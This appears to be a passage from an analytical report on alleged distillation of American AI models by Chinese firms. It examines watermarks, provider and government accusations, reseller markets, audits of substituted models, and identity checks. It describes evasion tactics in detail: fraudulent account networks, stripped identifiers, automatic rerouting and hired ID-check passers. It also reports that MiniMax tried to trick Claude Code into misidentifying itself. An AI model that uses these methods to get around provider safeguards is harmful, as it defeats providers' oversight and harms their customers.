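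A provider could make the web a less likely explanation for a mark by using a separate key, or a separate planted association, for each group of accounts it suspects. Suppose it sends answers with one mark only to a cluster of 500 linked accounts, and a model released six months later carries that mark and no other. The mark is then unlikely to have come from ordinary web pages, unless someone published the answers those accounts received. An outsider could reasonably treat this as proof that answers sold to the cluster ended up in the model. But nobody has yet tested the whole procedure, and the experiments on its parts used small student models that mostly went through a single round of imitation. It is uncertain whether an account-specific mark would survive in a large commercial model after mixing with other data and months of reinforcement learning.

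Failing to find a mark would not clear a suspect. Xu's fingerprint missed 45% of the students that trained on marked answers, and Pan's copiers removed their marks entirely. Finding a mark could identify only the accounts that received the answers. Investigators would still need the provider's records to learn who controlled those accounts and whether they passed the answers on.

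## What account records and official reports show

Only the provider has the records that might connect a group of accounts to a company, so most of what the public knows about copying campaigns comes from the providers that complain about them, especially Anthropic. Three US security agencies also issued an advisory in September 2026.

### Accusations in 2025 and 2026

The first accusations had few details. According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models*, OpenAI announced in early 2025 that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distilling OpenAI's models, and that DeepSeek was among the companies under investigation.

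On 12 February 2026 OpenAI wrote to the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes parts of the letter. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of free-riding on American research and described Chinese companies that reached its models through third-party routers and unauthorised resellers. It also said Chinese copiers had moved beyond collecting reasoning traces and now combined generated data, large-scale cleaning and a form of reinforcement learning. The quoted passages do not include the number of accounts or requests.

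Google reported the same day that one campaign had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to try to reproduce its reasoning in languages other than English. The passages in Computer Weekly do not identify the culprit, although Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, counts Google among the companies that accused Chinese firms that month.

On 23 February Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its reply) to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It listed what each company wanted. DeepSeek wanted reasoning, answers graded against criteria, and replies to politically sensitive questions that Chinese censors would accept. Moonshot wanted coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. MiniMax concentrated on coding agents and their use of tools.

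The White House made a similar accusation in a memo on 23 April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June, Anthropic wrote to US lawmakers about Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Anthropic published its largest set of accusations on 10 September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists seven companies from that report: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. Сизов's *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (2026) gives a total of nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns.

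The table gives Anthropic's figures for each company. The daily averages are simple divisions.

| Published in 2026 | Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period | Average per day | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not given | – | about 24,000 for all three companies |
| 23 February | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | not given | – | hundreds of the 24,000 |
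| 23 February | MiniMax | over 13 million | not given | – | part of the 24,000 |
| June | Alibaba | 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June | 640,000 | about 25,000 |
| 10 September | Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million | over 3,500 |
| 10 September | Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| 10 September | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 | – |
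| 10 September | Z.AI | over 3.4 million | June and July | 56,000 | 273 in one ten-day operation |

The rise from 16 million to nearly 200 million is a poor measure of how fast copying grew. Anthropic gave no dates for the February campaigns, so nobody can work out their daily rate. Anthropic may also have become better at finding copiers by September, and the September figures, unlike the February ones, seem to include requests that Chinese companies forwarded from their own customers.

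The two Alibaba figures overlap from the start of May to 5 June, so adding them could count some exchanges twice. It is also odd that the larger campaign used about a seventh as many accounts as the smaller one. Anthropic treated the 151 million exchanges as one campaign because the accounts all used the same fixed prompt, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). This may explain the difference, because accounts that Alibaba used in some other way would fall outside that count.

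### From a group of accounts to a company

To accuse a company of distillation, a provider has to show that the accounts acted together, that the company was behind them, and that the company wanted the answers for training. Providers usually have good evidence that accounts acted together. For example, DeepSeek's accounts sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times and shared payment methods. Anthropic interpreted this as load balancing, in which software spreads work over many accounts so that none reaches its limit.

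The fixed prompt in the Alibaba case is strong evidence of the same kind, since thousands of strangers would not independently write the same instruction. It points to a common operator, but that operator may not be Alibaba. A reseller could add a hidden instruction to requests from unrelated customers and sell the resulting logs. In its June letter, Anthropic attributed the earlier campaign to operators "affiliated with" Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory, which could include a contractor.

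Anthropic used network addresses, the technical details attached to requests, and signs of shared infrastructure to link the accounts to companies. In some cases, other firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms. In its most specific attributions, Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched details in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff.

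Anthropic has not published those details. To give an invented example, a programming tool might send the name of its working folder, which might include a user name that a programmer also uses on a professional networking site. One such match could be a coincidence, or a forgery, since the customer's own software supplies the information. Dozens of matches with people at one company, across accounts that share a payment card, would be hard to explain as either. Outsiders do not know whether Anthropic had one match or dozens.

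Matching accounts to a company's staff also doesn't show whether they were working on a company project, since employees of AI companies use rival models for their ordinary coding. Programming jobs in SERA took an average of 35 requests each. At that rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to about 4,300 jobs, which a hundred engineers could complete in a couple of months of ordinary work. DeepSeek's volume alone would therefore not show a campaign, and Anthropic's accusation depends on the content and timing of the requests. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges are much harder to explain as employees acting on their own.

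Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running and checked its timing against MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This suggests that someone controlled the traffic centrally and was watching for new releases. It is weaker evidence of distillation, because many legitimate customers also switch to a new model on the day it appears, and a reseller's customers would do so without any central decision. Anthropic did not report how much of its other heavy users' traffic moved that day, so readers cannot judge how unusual the switch was.

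Attribution of this kind will probably get harder, because Anthropic's disclosure that request details had identified researchers also alerts future copiers. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that by September the US agencies were describing operators who remove identifying information from their requests.

### What the answers were for

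Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so it can establish that a Chinese company broke its access rules just by showing who sent the requests. To call the activity distillation, it must also show why they were sent, and the best evidence of that is in the prompts.

Some prompts make little sense except as a way of producing training data. DeepSeek's accounts repeatedly asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. An ordinary customer who already has the answer rarely needs that. The instruction that Alibaba's operators added to each request likewise made Claude set out its reasoning before answering. Requests for grading are more ambiguous. The grades could supply rewards for reinforcement learning, as Anthropic believes they did, but companies also use strong models to check the quality of their own products.

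In Alibaba's case, Anthropic goes further and claims, according to Infobae, that the reasoning became fine-tuning data for three generations of Qwen models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7). The fixed prompt is not enough to support this claim. Anthropic also says that Alibaba used Claude to build its internal training systems and to research model designs, and it may have learned from those requests where the reasoning was going. Engineers who ask Claude to fix a training program may paste in code that names the data and the model. This is a guess, but it would explain why the accusation is so specific.

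Some forbidden uses, such as using Claude to write training software, are not distillation. An engineer who does this has not trained a model on Claude's answers, even if the software later trains a model.

Anthropic says that, in one of the September cases, Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if its own Kimi model had written them. It forwarded nearly 300,000 requests in ten days, mostly to Claude's Opus models, through accounts located mainly in Singapore and Japan. In another September case, DeepSeek allegedly did something similar with requests from people who used its models through outside programming tools, including Anthropic's own Claude Code. Its software recognised those requests by certain strings of text and sent them to Opus.

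If this is true, the customers received a different model from the one they had chosen, and could not tell. The substitute was probably better, at least in Anthropic's view, but the customers had not agreed to send their text to an American company. Anthropic says some of the text contained sensitive information about individuals, multinational companies and people connected to governments. It also says it does not know whether Moonshot told its customers.

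Forwarding requests is not by itself distillation. A company might do it to keep its customers satisfied when it is short of computing power or its own model answers poorly. But forwarding would also be a very good way to collect training data based on real customers' prompts. Anthropic counts the practice as illicit distillation. Its records would show the forwarded requests but not whether Moonshot or DeepSeek kept the replies. Infobae separately reports that Moonshot bypassed the usual protections to extract Claude's reasoning traces, which is more consistent with training a model than with serving customers.

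Z.AI's case has the most exact figures. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges in which Z.AI extracted reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 and then cleaned it for use in its GLM models. The exchanges came from 273 accounts over ten days, or about 280 per account per day.

### The advisory of 8 September

Two days before Anthropic's September report, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The targets included Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok.

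The agencies describe well-organised operations. The companies sent requests through the providers' own APIs, cloud services, unauthorised resellers and aggregators that strip out information about the user. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers, and StepFun pooled its employees' accounts, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). When a provider blocked one route, software automatically switched to another. The companies also checked the quality of the answers in case a provider was spoiling them. MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

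The agencies' warning signs for providers include activity around the clock with no human pauses, and new subscriptions that reach their maximum use immediately. These are useful leads, but a programmer who leaves a coding agent running overnight produces the same signs.

The agencies list the American models that they say each company copied. The list for DeepSeek is inconsistent with its models' release dates. The agencies say DeepSeek used twelve models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025.

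| Model on the agencies' list | Release | Available before R1? | Available by mid-2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Mini" | July 2024 if this means GPT-4o mini, April 2025 if it means GPT-4.1 mini | Perhaps | Yes |
| "GPT-4 Nano" | April 2025, if this means GPT-4.1 nano | No | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | No | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | Spring 2025 | No | Yes |
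| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | No | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | No | Barely |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | No | No |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | No | No |

At least nine of the twelve models came out too late to have been used to train the original R1, and three came out after the period in which DeepSeek supposedly copied them. DeepSeek kept using the names for later models, releasing updated versions of V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May, then V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. If the agencies meant these later versions, DeepSeek could have copied most of the models on the list, though the end date of mid-2025 is still wrong. But in the same passage they describe R1 as a model "released in early 2025", so a reader would naturally assume they meant the original.

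The dates in MiniMax's entry conflict in a similar way. The agencies say that MiniMax improved its M2 model with data from several sources, including Gemini 3 Pro, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, before Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. The dates would again fit if the agencies meant a later version, such as M2.1. The dates in StepFun's entry are consistent, because all the models on its list were available in the period given, late 2025 to early 2026.

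Moonshot's list also includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. It does not belong on a list of extracted proprietary abilities, because anyone can download it and run it without an account, and its licence does not forbid training on its answers. Another entry is GPT-3, which dates from 2020, so Moonshot would have had little to learn from it in 2025. One of Google's image generators appears twice, as "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and under its nickname, "Nano Banana".

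The agencies do not explain where their lists of models came from. They could easily have made mistakes like these by copying names from a company's software settings or data files, which tend to list every model that anyone there has tried. Those settings or files would be good evidence that the company had used the models, but much weaker evidence that it had trained a particular product on them. Because of the wrong dates, the advisory as written cannot support the claim that the R1 released in January 2025 was trained on output from Claude or GPT-5, though DeepSeek may still have copied American models.

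The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the data acquired through distillation. DeepSeek's technical report had said that the figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. SecureWorld points out that the agencies offer no accounting of their own. At API prices, the data could have been very cheap. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would have cost about $4,500 if the replies averaged 2,000 tokens at $15 per million. DeepSeek may have bought far more from Anthropic and others, but the purchase price is probably the wrong measure because it does not show how much research and computing the answers replaced.

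### Whether the agencies confirm the providers

Some of the evidence in the agencies' official advisory comes from Anthropic. The agencies repeat Anthropic's report that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours and its description of how DeepSeek asked for reasoning. According to SecureWorld, they also cite industry disclosures about networks with tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. When the agencies and Anthropic agree on such points, they may be relying on the same logs.

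Other details would be hard to find in a provider's logs. Anthropic can see a request arrive from a cloud service, but it would not normally see the software in China that chose that service because it was cheaper, or the copier grading answers for signs of tampering. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, so the agencies may have evidence that no provider has. If so, they have published their conclusions without it, and outsiders can only decide how far to trust those conclusions.

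The agencies' and Anthropic's claims about Z.AI agree on the model, the period and the rough amount. The agencies say that by mid-2026 the company had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop reasoning. Anthropic attributes 3.4 million exchanges in June and July to Z.AI, which would come to 6.8 billion tokens if each reply had 2,000.

The claims about Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, are harder to reconcile. The agencies say Moonshot took significant data from it to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or the related Mythos-class models. Infobae's summary describes Z.AI trying to extract Fable's cybersecurity skills, finding its defences too strong and turning to Opus 4.6. If that was the one case, the report doesn't support the agencies' claim about Moonshot's use of Fable. But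 the report covers selected examples, so Anthropic may have left that use out.

The agencies' broadest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' development rather than a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but a company can run a large, sophisticated campaign to collect something that plays only a small part in its development. To test the claim, an investigator would need to know what else went into the models, including the companies' own data, reinforcement learning and research.

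The agencies also say that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". US intelligence agencies normally use "likely" for a probability between 55% and 80%. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stresses that awareness is not direction, and SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction in the advisory. Awareness also requires little, since any Chinese official who followed the news would have known of the allegation after Anthropic publicly accused three of the six companies in February. The agencies may mean that officials knew earlier and from the companies themselves, which would be a more serious claim, but they do not say so.

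### How the accused have replied

The Chinese government has denied the accusations more clearly than the companies have. Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy, rejected the advisory as a "deliberate attack on China's development and progress in the AI industry" (Shepard, 2026, *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US*). In the statement, Liu objected to the motive behind the advisory and did not address particular accounts, dates or models.

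None of the six companies in the advisory immediately answered Shepard's questions. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately comment on Anthropic's figure of 151 million exchanges either. Alibaba has, however, denied a separate allegation about the supply of computer chips. The closest DeepSeek has come to defending itself is its statement in *Nature* about V3's base model, which it made a year before the advisory.

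A company's silence is weak evidence that it copied a model, because an innocent company would also have reason to say nothing if it expected sanctions or lawsuits and its lawyers advised it not to comment. The companies could also have trouble truthfully denying everything if some of their engineers use Claude despite the ban.

Engadget reports that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI, an American company, had used OpenAI's outputs to train its models. Such an admission is stronger evidence than anything in the published cases against the Chinese companies, because it comes from someone who knows what went into the training and has an interest in denying it.

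### Counts that outsiders cannot check

SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, the online companion to a think tank's October 2026 report, describes Anthropic's February and June figures as a provider's allegations that nobody has independently verified. The same is true of the September figures. Outsiders cannot see the logs, and Anthropic has not published its rules for which requests to count.

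Those rules could make the totals too high or too low. SCSP treats the figures as lower bounds because Anthropic can count only what it has detected. But some of the accounts belonged to resellers that mixed copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. If Anthropic counted every request from those accounts, the totals include some from unrelated customers. If it left out requests that looked ordinary, it may have missed copying that used ordinary prompts.

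Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and it argued in a February post that distillation strengthens the case for them. In June it asked lawmakers to penalise Chinese laboratories. The same company collected the data, chose the definitions and drew the political conclusion. That doesn't make its numbers false, and a company has some reason not to publicise that strangers used 151 million exchanges to copy its product. An outside auditor could check the work without publishing customers' prompts by drawing a random sample of the counted exchanges and examining how Anthropic tied each one to a company. A second provider could also check its own records for the same payment cards and network addresses. Anthropic says that industry partners corroborated some of its findings, but it doesn't name the partners or say which findings.

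Claims of success against copiers are also hard to verify. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. A fall in detected copying could mean that copiers are getting less data or that some of them have learned to avoid detection, and a provider cannot easily tell which from its own count.

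### Whether the answers improved the models

Even perfect records of who asked and why would not show what the copier gained, because the provider's logs contain nothing about the copier's model before or after training. A provider can count 13 million answers, but the copier may have thrown most of them away or trained on them with little effect. In small experiments, training a student model on a teacher model's answers has produced both large gains and losses, depending heavily on what the student could already do.

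The most direct hint that the answers mattered is an alleged delay at Z.AI after they became harder to get. On 26 November 2026, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reported that Z.AI had missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. One unnamed person familiar with the matter said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason. If that is right, Z.AI probably could not easily replace the American answers, since losing them helped delay its main product.

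The report supports Anthropic's claim that its defences had begun to work, with evidence from the copier's side that Anthropic's own logs could not provide. But its explanation for the delay comes from one anonymous source, who called it only a partial cause, and companies often miss release dates for models of that size. Z.AI did not immediately comment. That same week it released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as others three or four times its size.

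## Resellers and identity checks

According to Anthropic, the Chinese laboratories it accused reached Claude through commercial resellers. The same market serves programmers, students and university researchers in China who want Claude for their own work but cannot buy it directly.

### How a transfer station works

To open a Claude account, a customer needs a phone number, a credit card and a billing address from a country where Anthropic sells access. Transfer stations, the unauthorised resellers that serve China, remove the need for all three, as Qian (2026) explains in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*. The customer pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and connects their software to the station's server, which is outside China. The server forwards each request under one of the station's own accounts and passes back the reply, so Anthropic sees only an account holder in a permitted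 country.

Other businesses supply the stations. Account merchants register or buy accounts in bulk, and specialists provide phone numbers and payment cards. Few of these businesses do more than one or two of these jobs, which makes the market hard to shut down. A station can buy more accounts if Anthropic closes the ones it has, and customers can move to another station if theirs disappears.

Stations typically charge one yuan for what Anthropic sells for a dollar, a discount of about 86% at seven yuan to the dollar. Qian explains the low prices using public discussions and informal conversations. Stations collect free sign-up credits, resell other people's unused allowances and exploit educational discounts. They also split subscriptions among customers, because a $200 monthly plan allows far more use than $200 would buy through the API. Some merchants pay with stolen cards, though nobody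 knows how many. Stations can also save money by secretly substituting a cheaper model, or earn more by selling their customers' conversations.

The regional bans create demand for resellers, and low prices increase it. *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, an unverified post on the forum LessWrong, quotes $7.50 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.8 at the most reputable relays, against $4.20 for Z.AI's GLM-5.2. If these prices are right, a Chinese programmer can use Claude for less than twice the price of a domestic model.

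Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region bans* that Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic, confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning data and later more than 80,000. Nearly all of the first group ran one of two free programs by the same developer. Anyone can install these programs, so some of the 80,000 may be private relays that a few colleagues share. Qian mentions developers who built their own relays to keep their data away from the stations.

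Seventeen of the relays sent about 81 gigabytes to Anthropic's API and received 1.4 gigabytes, a ratio of 58 to 1. Markovic notes that this could fit large-scale automated querying, although Team Cymru could not read the prompts. It also fits ordinary programming, since coding agents in the SERA experiments reread about 97 tokens for each one they wrote. A copier who sent short questions and collected long answers would receive more data than they sent. The traffic therefore probably came from coding agents, but that does not rule out a copier collecting programming sessions.

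Payment records are no better at separating copiers from programmers. In Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026), 40 of the 100 services surveyed accepted cryptocurrency. Payments from wallets with suspected links to China rose in the days after new American models came out. Chainalysis, which sells software for tracing such payments, suggests that buyers wanted the new abilities quickly, but says its data cannot confirm the cause. Even if that is the cause, it would not identify the buyers as copiers, because programmers want the newest model just as much.

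### Aggregators, cloud platforms and shared subscriptions

Many intermediaries operate with the providers' permission. Aggregators such as OpenRouter sell access to many companies' models through one interface. Developers use them to manage keys, reduce costs and switch models when one fails, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). gogoduck912, a pseudonymous blogger, puts OpenRouter's annualised revenue at $50 million in early 2026.

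The NSA, CISA and FBI say Chinese companies use aggregators that strip out user data. The aggregators might do this for an honest reason, such as keeping their customers' details from the model providers. Whatever the reason, the provider loses information it could have used to link accounts.

Amazon and Google sell Claude through their own cloud platforms and manage the customers' accounts. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how both platforms can log what each account does. But if a copier uses Anthropic's API and two clouds at once, each company holds only part of the evidence. The agencies say Chinese companies spread their requests this way to avoid detection at any single point.

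Most relays run the same program, which converts subscriptions into API access and bills each user separately. A dozen people can share one subscription this way, and the provider may see only one very busy subscriber.

### A network of 20,000 accounts

Anthropic's best-known example is a network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that spread its requests across Anthropic's API and third-party cloud platforms. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. The network also mixed copiers' requests with those of other customers, which Anthropic interprets as a way to make detection harder.

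Qian thinks Anthropic and the White House have misread this market by treating the proxies as tools that a few laboratories designed for copying. A reseller with thousands of ordinary customers would produce the same mixture of traffic without trying to hide anyone, and a laboratory might be just one of its larger customers. The ordinary customers also help pay for the accounts, servers and staff, as Lawfare points out, so a copier can use a large network without building one.

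Anthropic's February accusation involved about 24,000 accounts. Anthropic did not say whether the network's 20,000 accounts were among them. If they were, more than four-fifths of the 24,000 belonged to a reseller with other customers.

### Conversations for sale

A copier may not need to send any requests, because the operator of an ordinary relay can read and keep the full text of the messages passing through it. Encryption protects each message on its way to the relay and again on its way to the provider, but the relay decrypts it in between. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes to fix this weakness with protected hardware.

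Programming sessions are probably the most valuable records because they contain real tasks, and the customer's next message often shows whether the answer worked. A station with 1,000 customers who each give a coding agent five jobs a day would record 16,000 sessions in just over three days, as many as the largest training set in SERA. The station's records might be less useful for training than SERA's because Claude returns only a summary of its reasoning, though a copier could partly make up for that by expanding the summaries.

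Someone who buys a reseller's records of prompts and answers has no account with the provider, so the provider has no payment card or network address to examine. The prompts look ordinary because ordinary customers wrote them for their own purposes. The provider might detect the reseller, but its logs would not identify the buyer. Serving weaker answers would affect the buyer only if the provider already suspected the reseller. A watermark in every answer could still reach the buyer's model, but investigators would trace a mark specific to certain accounts back to the reseller.

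Nobody outside the trade knows how large it is. Several Chinese developers claim that resellers offer cheap access only to attract customers and make their real profit from the logs. Qian treats systematic resale as unverified. Collections of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning with no clear origin circulate on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, but someone could have made them with an ordinary account. Buying access and testing it would not settle the matter either, because a relay can store conversations and still return correct answers, as Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *What the Middleman Delivers*.

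### Which model answered

Researchers have had more success testing what resellers deliver. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) and a study by Wu and colleagues all compared resellers' answers with those from an official or reference API. In the table, an endpoint is one model as sold by one reseller.

| Study | Sample | Test | Flagged |
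|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 endpoints at 3 resellers, late 2025 | Which known model do the answers most resemble? | 11 of 24 endpoints (46%) |
| Fang and colleagues | 28 endpoints on 6 platforms | Do answers about obscure facts match the reference? | 7 of 28 endpoints (25%) |
| Wu and colleagues | 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 | Is accuracy on 25 selected questions the same? | 9 of 20 resellers (45%) |

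Zhang and colleagues identified 17 unofficial services, which they call shadow APIs, in the code behind 187 research papers, then tested three of the services. (Qian writes that they audited all 17.) Their main tool, LLMmap, converts a model's answers to chosen questions into numbers and finds the closest match in a database of models. In a trial with known models, it wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time. At that rate, testing 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm on average.

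Of the 11 endpoints that failed, four matched a small open-weight model from another developer, two that should have served DeepSeek's reasoning model matched its non-reasoning version, and one matched an earlier dated version of the model on sale. The other four matched a larger or newer model from the right family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, so a failure does not always mean that the customer got something worse. A reseller might substitute a larger or newer model if it could not get the cheaper one, or the test may have confused closely related models.

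Even the matches that most strongly suggest a swap are uncertain. The models that two resellers sold as GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese model. Yet their accuracy on a competition mathematics exam fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such a swap should cause a much larger drop. The resellers may have used a stronger model that was missing from the database, or sent different questions to different models.

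Even the right model can perform badly through a reseller. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the identity test at all three resellers but scored about 37% on a medical exam, compared with 84% through Google. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers cut the model's reasoning to save money. The three scores were almost identical, so the resellers may have shared a supplier, or something in the test may have affected all three.

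Fang and colleagues used facts so obscure that different models give different answers. They kept only questions that the reference model answered consistently, including those it consistently got wrong, then counted how often a suspect endpoint disagreed. If it disagrees on k of n questions, the probability of at least that many disagreements from an honest endpoint is at most

$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p_0^{\,j}(1-p_0)^{n-j}$$

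Here p₀ is a cautious upper estimate of how often the reference model disagrees with its own earlier answers. With 100 questions and a p₀ of 15%, the genuine model would produce at least 20 disagreements about 11% of the time, so 20 would prove little, but it would produce at least 30 only about once in 10,000 tests. The formula assumes that the disagreements are independent. In controlled trials, the method caught all 155 substitutions of a cheaper or similarly priced model and wrongly flagged none of the 16 genuine cases. With the 5% threshold that Fang and colleagues used, 28 honest endpoints should produce at most 1.4 flags on average, so seven flags are unlikely to be due to chance.

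Wu and colleagues asked each question five times. They flagged seven of the ten resellers that undercut official prices and two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time, so the result suggests a link with price but does not establish one. Zhang and colleagues found no link, but they studied only three resellers. The flagged faults also varied widely. One reseller's Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% through Anthropic, while another's GPT-6 Astra scored six points too low.

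When Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 reseller-model pairs had gained or lost a flag. Five resellers also reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests, and at least one charged customers for the extra tokens.

These percentages do not measure proven fraud. *API-TAIL* (2026) stresses that honest services change settings and add hidden instructions, which also alter answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) notes that a service may switch models to cope with heavy load. The tests also miss some cheating. In Wu's simulations, replacing a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper related model, triggered a flag only 4% of the time.

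The samples also leave out much of the Chinese market. Wu and colleagues chose English-language services that accepted credit cards or PayPal, and sent every request from the United States. Transfer stations that sell Claude in yuan at a seventh of its price have more reason to cheat, but these results do not measure how often they do.

### Training on the wrong teacher

A copier who buys through a reseller may train on answers from the wrong model. In the worst case Qian describes, a reseller labels answers from Qwen or GLM as Claude's. Alibaba makes Qwen and Z.AI makes GLM, so either company could pay such a reseller for answers from its own model.

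A reseller that substituted a slightly weaker model would probably hurt a developer with a strong model more than one with a weak model, as would a provider that silently downgraded its model. False labels would also mislead a laboratory trying to find out whether Claude or GPT made the better teacher.

A copier with direct access to a reseller can test for this cheaply. Fang and colleagues put the cost of one audit of GPT-6 Astra at about 67 cents, once they had collected the reference answers. A dishonest reseller could try to recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model, so Fang and colleagues write new questions that resemble ordinary requests.

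A buyer of recorded conversations cannot query the model that produced them and has to identify it from the text alone. A classifier like the one that distinguished five chatbots by their style might detect Qwen's answers sold as Claude's. Claude Opus would probably be harder to distinguish from the cheaper Claude Sonnet.

Providers could remove much of the uncertainty about which model a reseller is serving by cryptographically signing each reply together with the model's name. Wu and colleagues cite proposals of this kind. A reseller's customers could then check which model they had bought, but a copier could also confirm that a set of stolen conversations came from Claude.

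### What identity checks close and leave open

Providers try to stop resellers mainly when the resellers open accounts. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking Claude users for a government photo ID and a live selfie after certain uses or warning signs. Qian calls this the strictest check on any major consumer AI service at the time. Anthropic has also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it says fraudsters exploited most. OpenAI warns that it may suspend accounts that use or resell its API from unsupported countries, according to Zhang and colleagues.

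These measures differ from the logs that *Beyond Training* describes, which tie a request to an account even if nobody has checked who is behind it. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Google's Vertex AI keeps them for 90 days as standard, with a separate 60-day arrangement for certain powerful models, including some versions of Claude.

| Measure | Route it makes harder | Route it leaves open |
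|---|---|---|
| Phone number, card and billing address | Signing up directly from China | Accounts from foreign merchants |
| Anthropic's ban on firms more than 50% owned from unsupported regions | Foreign subsidiaries that sign up under their own names | Contractors, resellers and firms with smaller Chinese stakes |
| Anthropic's photo ID and selfie | Accounts in invented names | Real people hired to pass the check, and sharing afterwards |
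| Anthropic's stricter checks on special programmes | Free or discounted accounts under false pretences | Accounts at full price |
| Request logs at OpenAI, Google and Amazon | Long campaigns within one company's service | Campaigns split between companies, and buyers of recorded conversations |
| Proposed customer checks for rented computing power | Training a large model on a foreign cloud | Training on the copier's own chips, or in small jobs |

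Qian describes agents who recruit people in poorer countries to pass identity checks in person. On an earlier black market for Worldcoin, a digital identity project, iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for less than $30. If a verified Claude account also cost $30, the 25,000 accounts in Anthropic's June accusation would have cost $750,000. At 2,000 tokens each and $15 per million tokens, the 28.8 million answers would have cost about $864,000, so buying verified accounts would have nearly doubled the total cost. A copier could spend only $75,000 by using 2,500 accounts, but each account would then handle ten times as many requests and be easier to notice.

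Identity checks can therefore make monitoring more effective even when copiers know how to beat them. But Anthropic checks only selected users, so the checks add no cost to many accounts, and a reseller can still serve dozens of customers through one verified account. Qian acknowledges using Claude from mainland China through a VPN server in Singapore without triggering the check.
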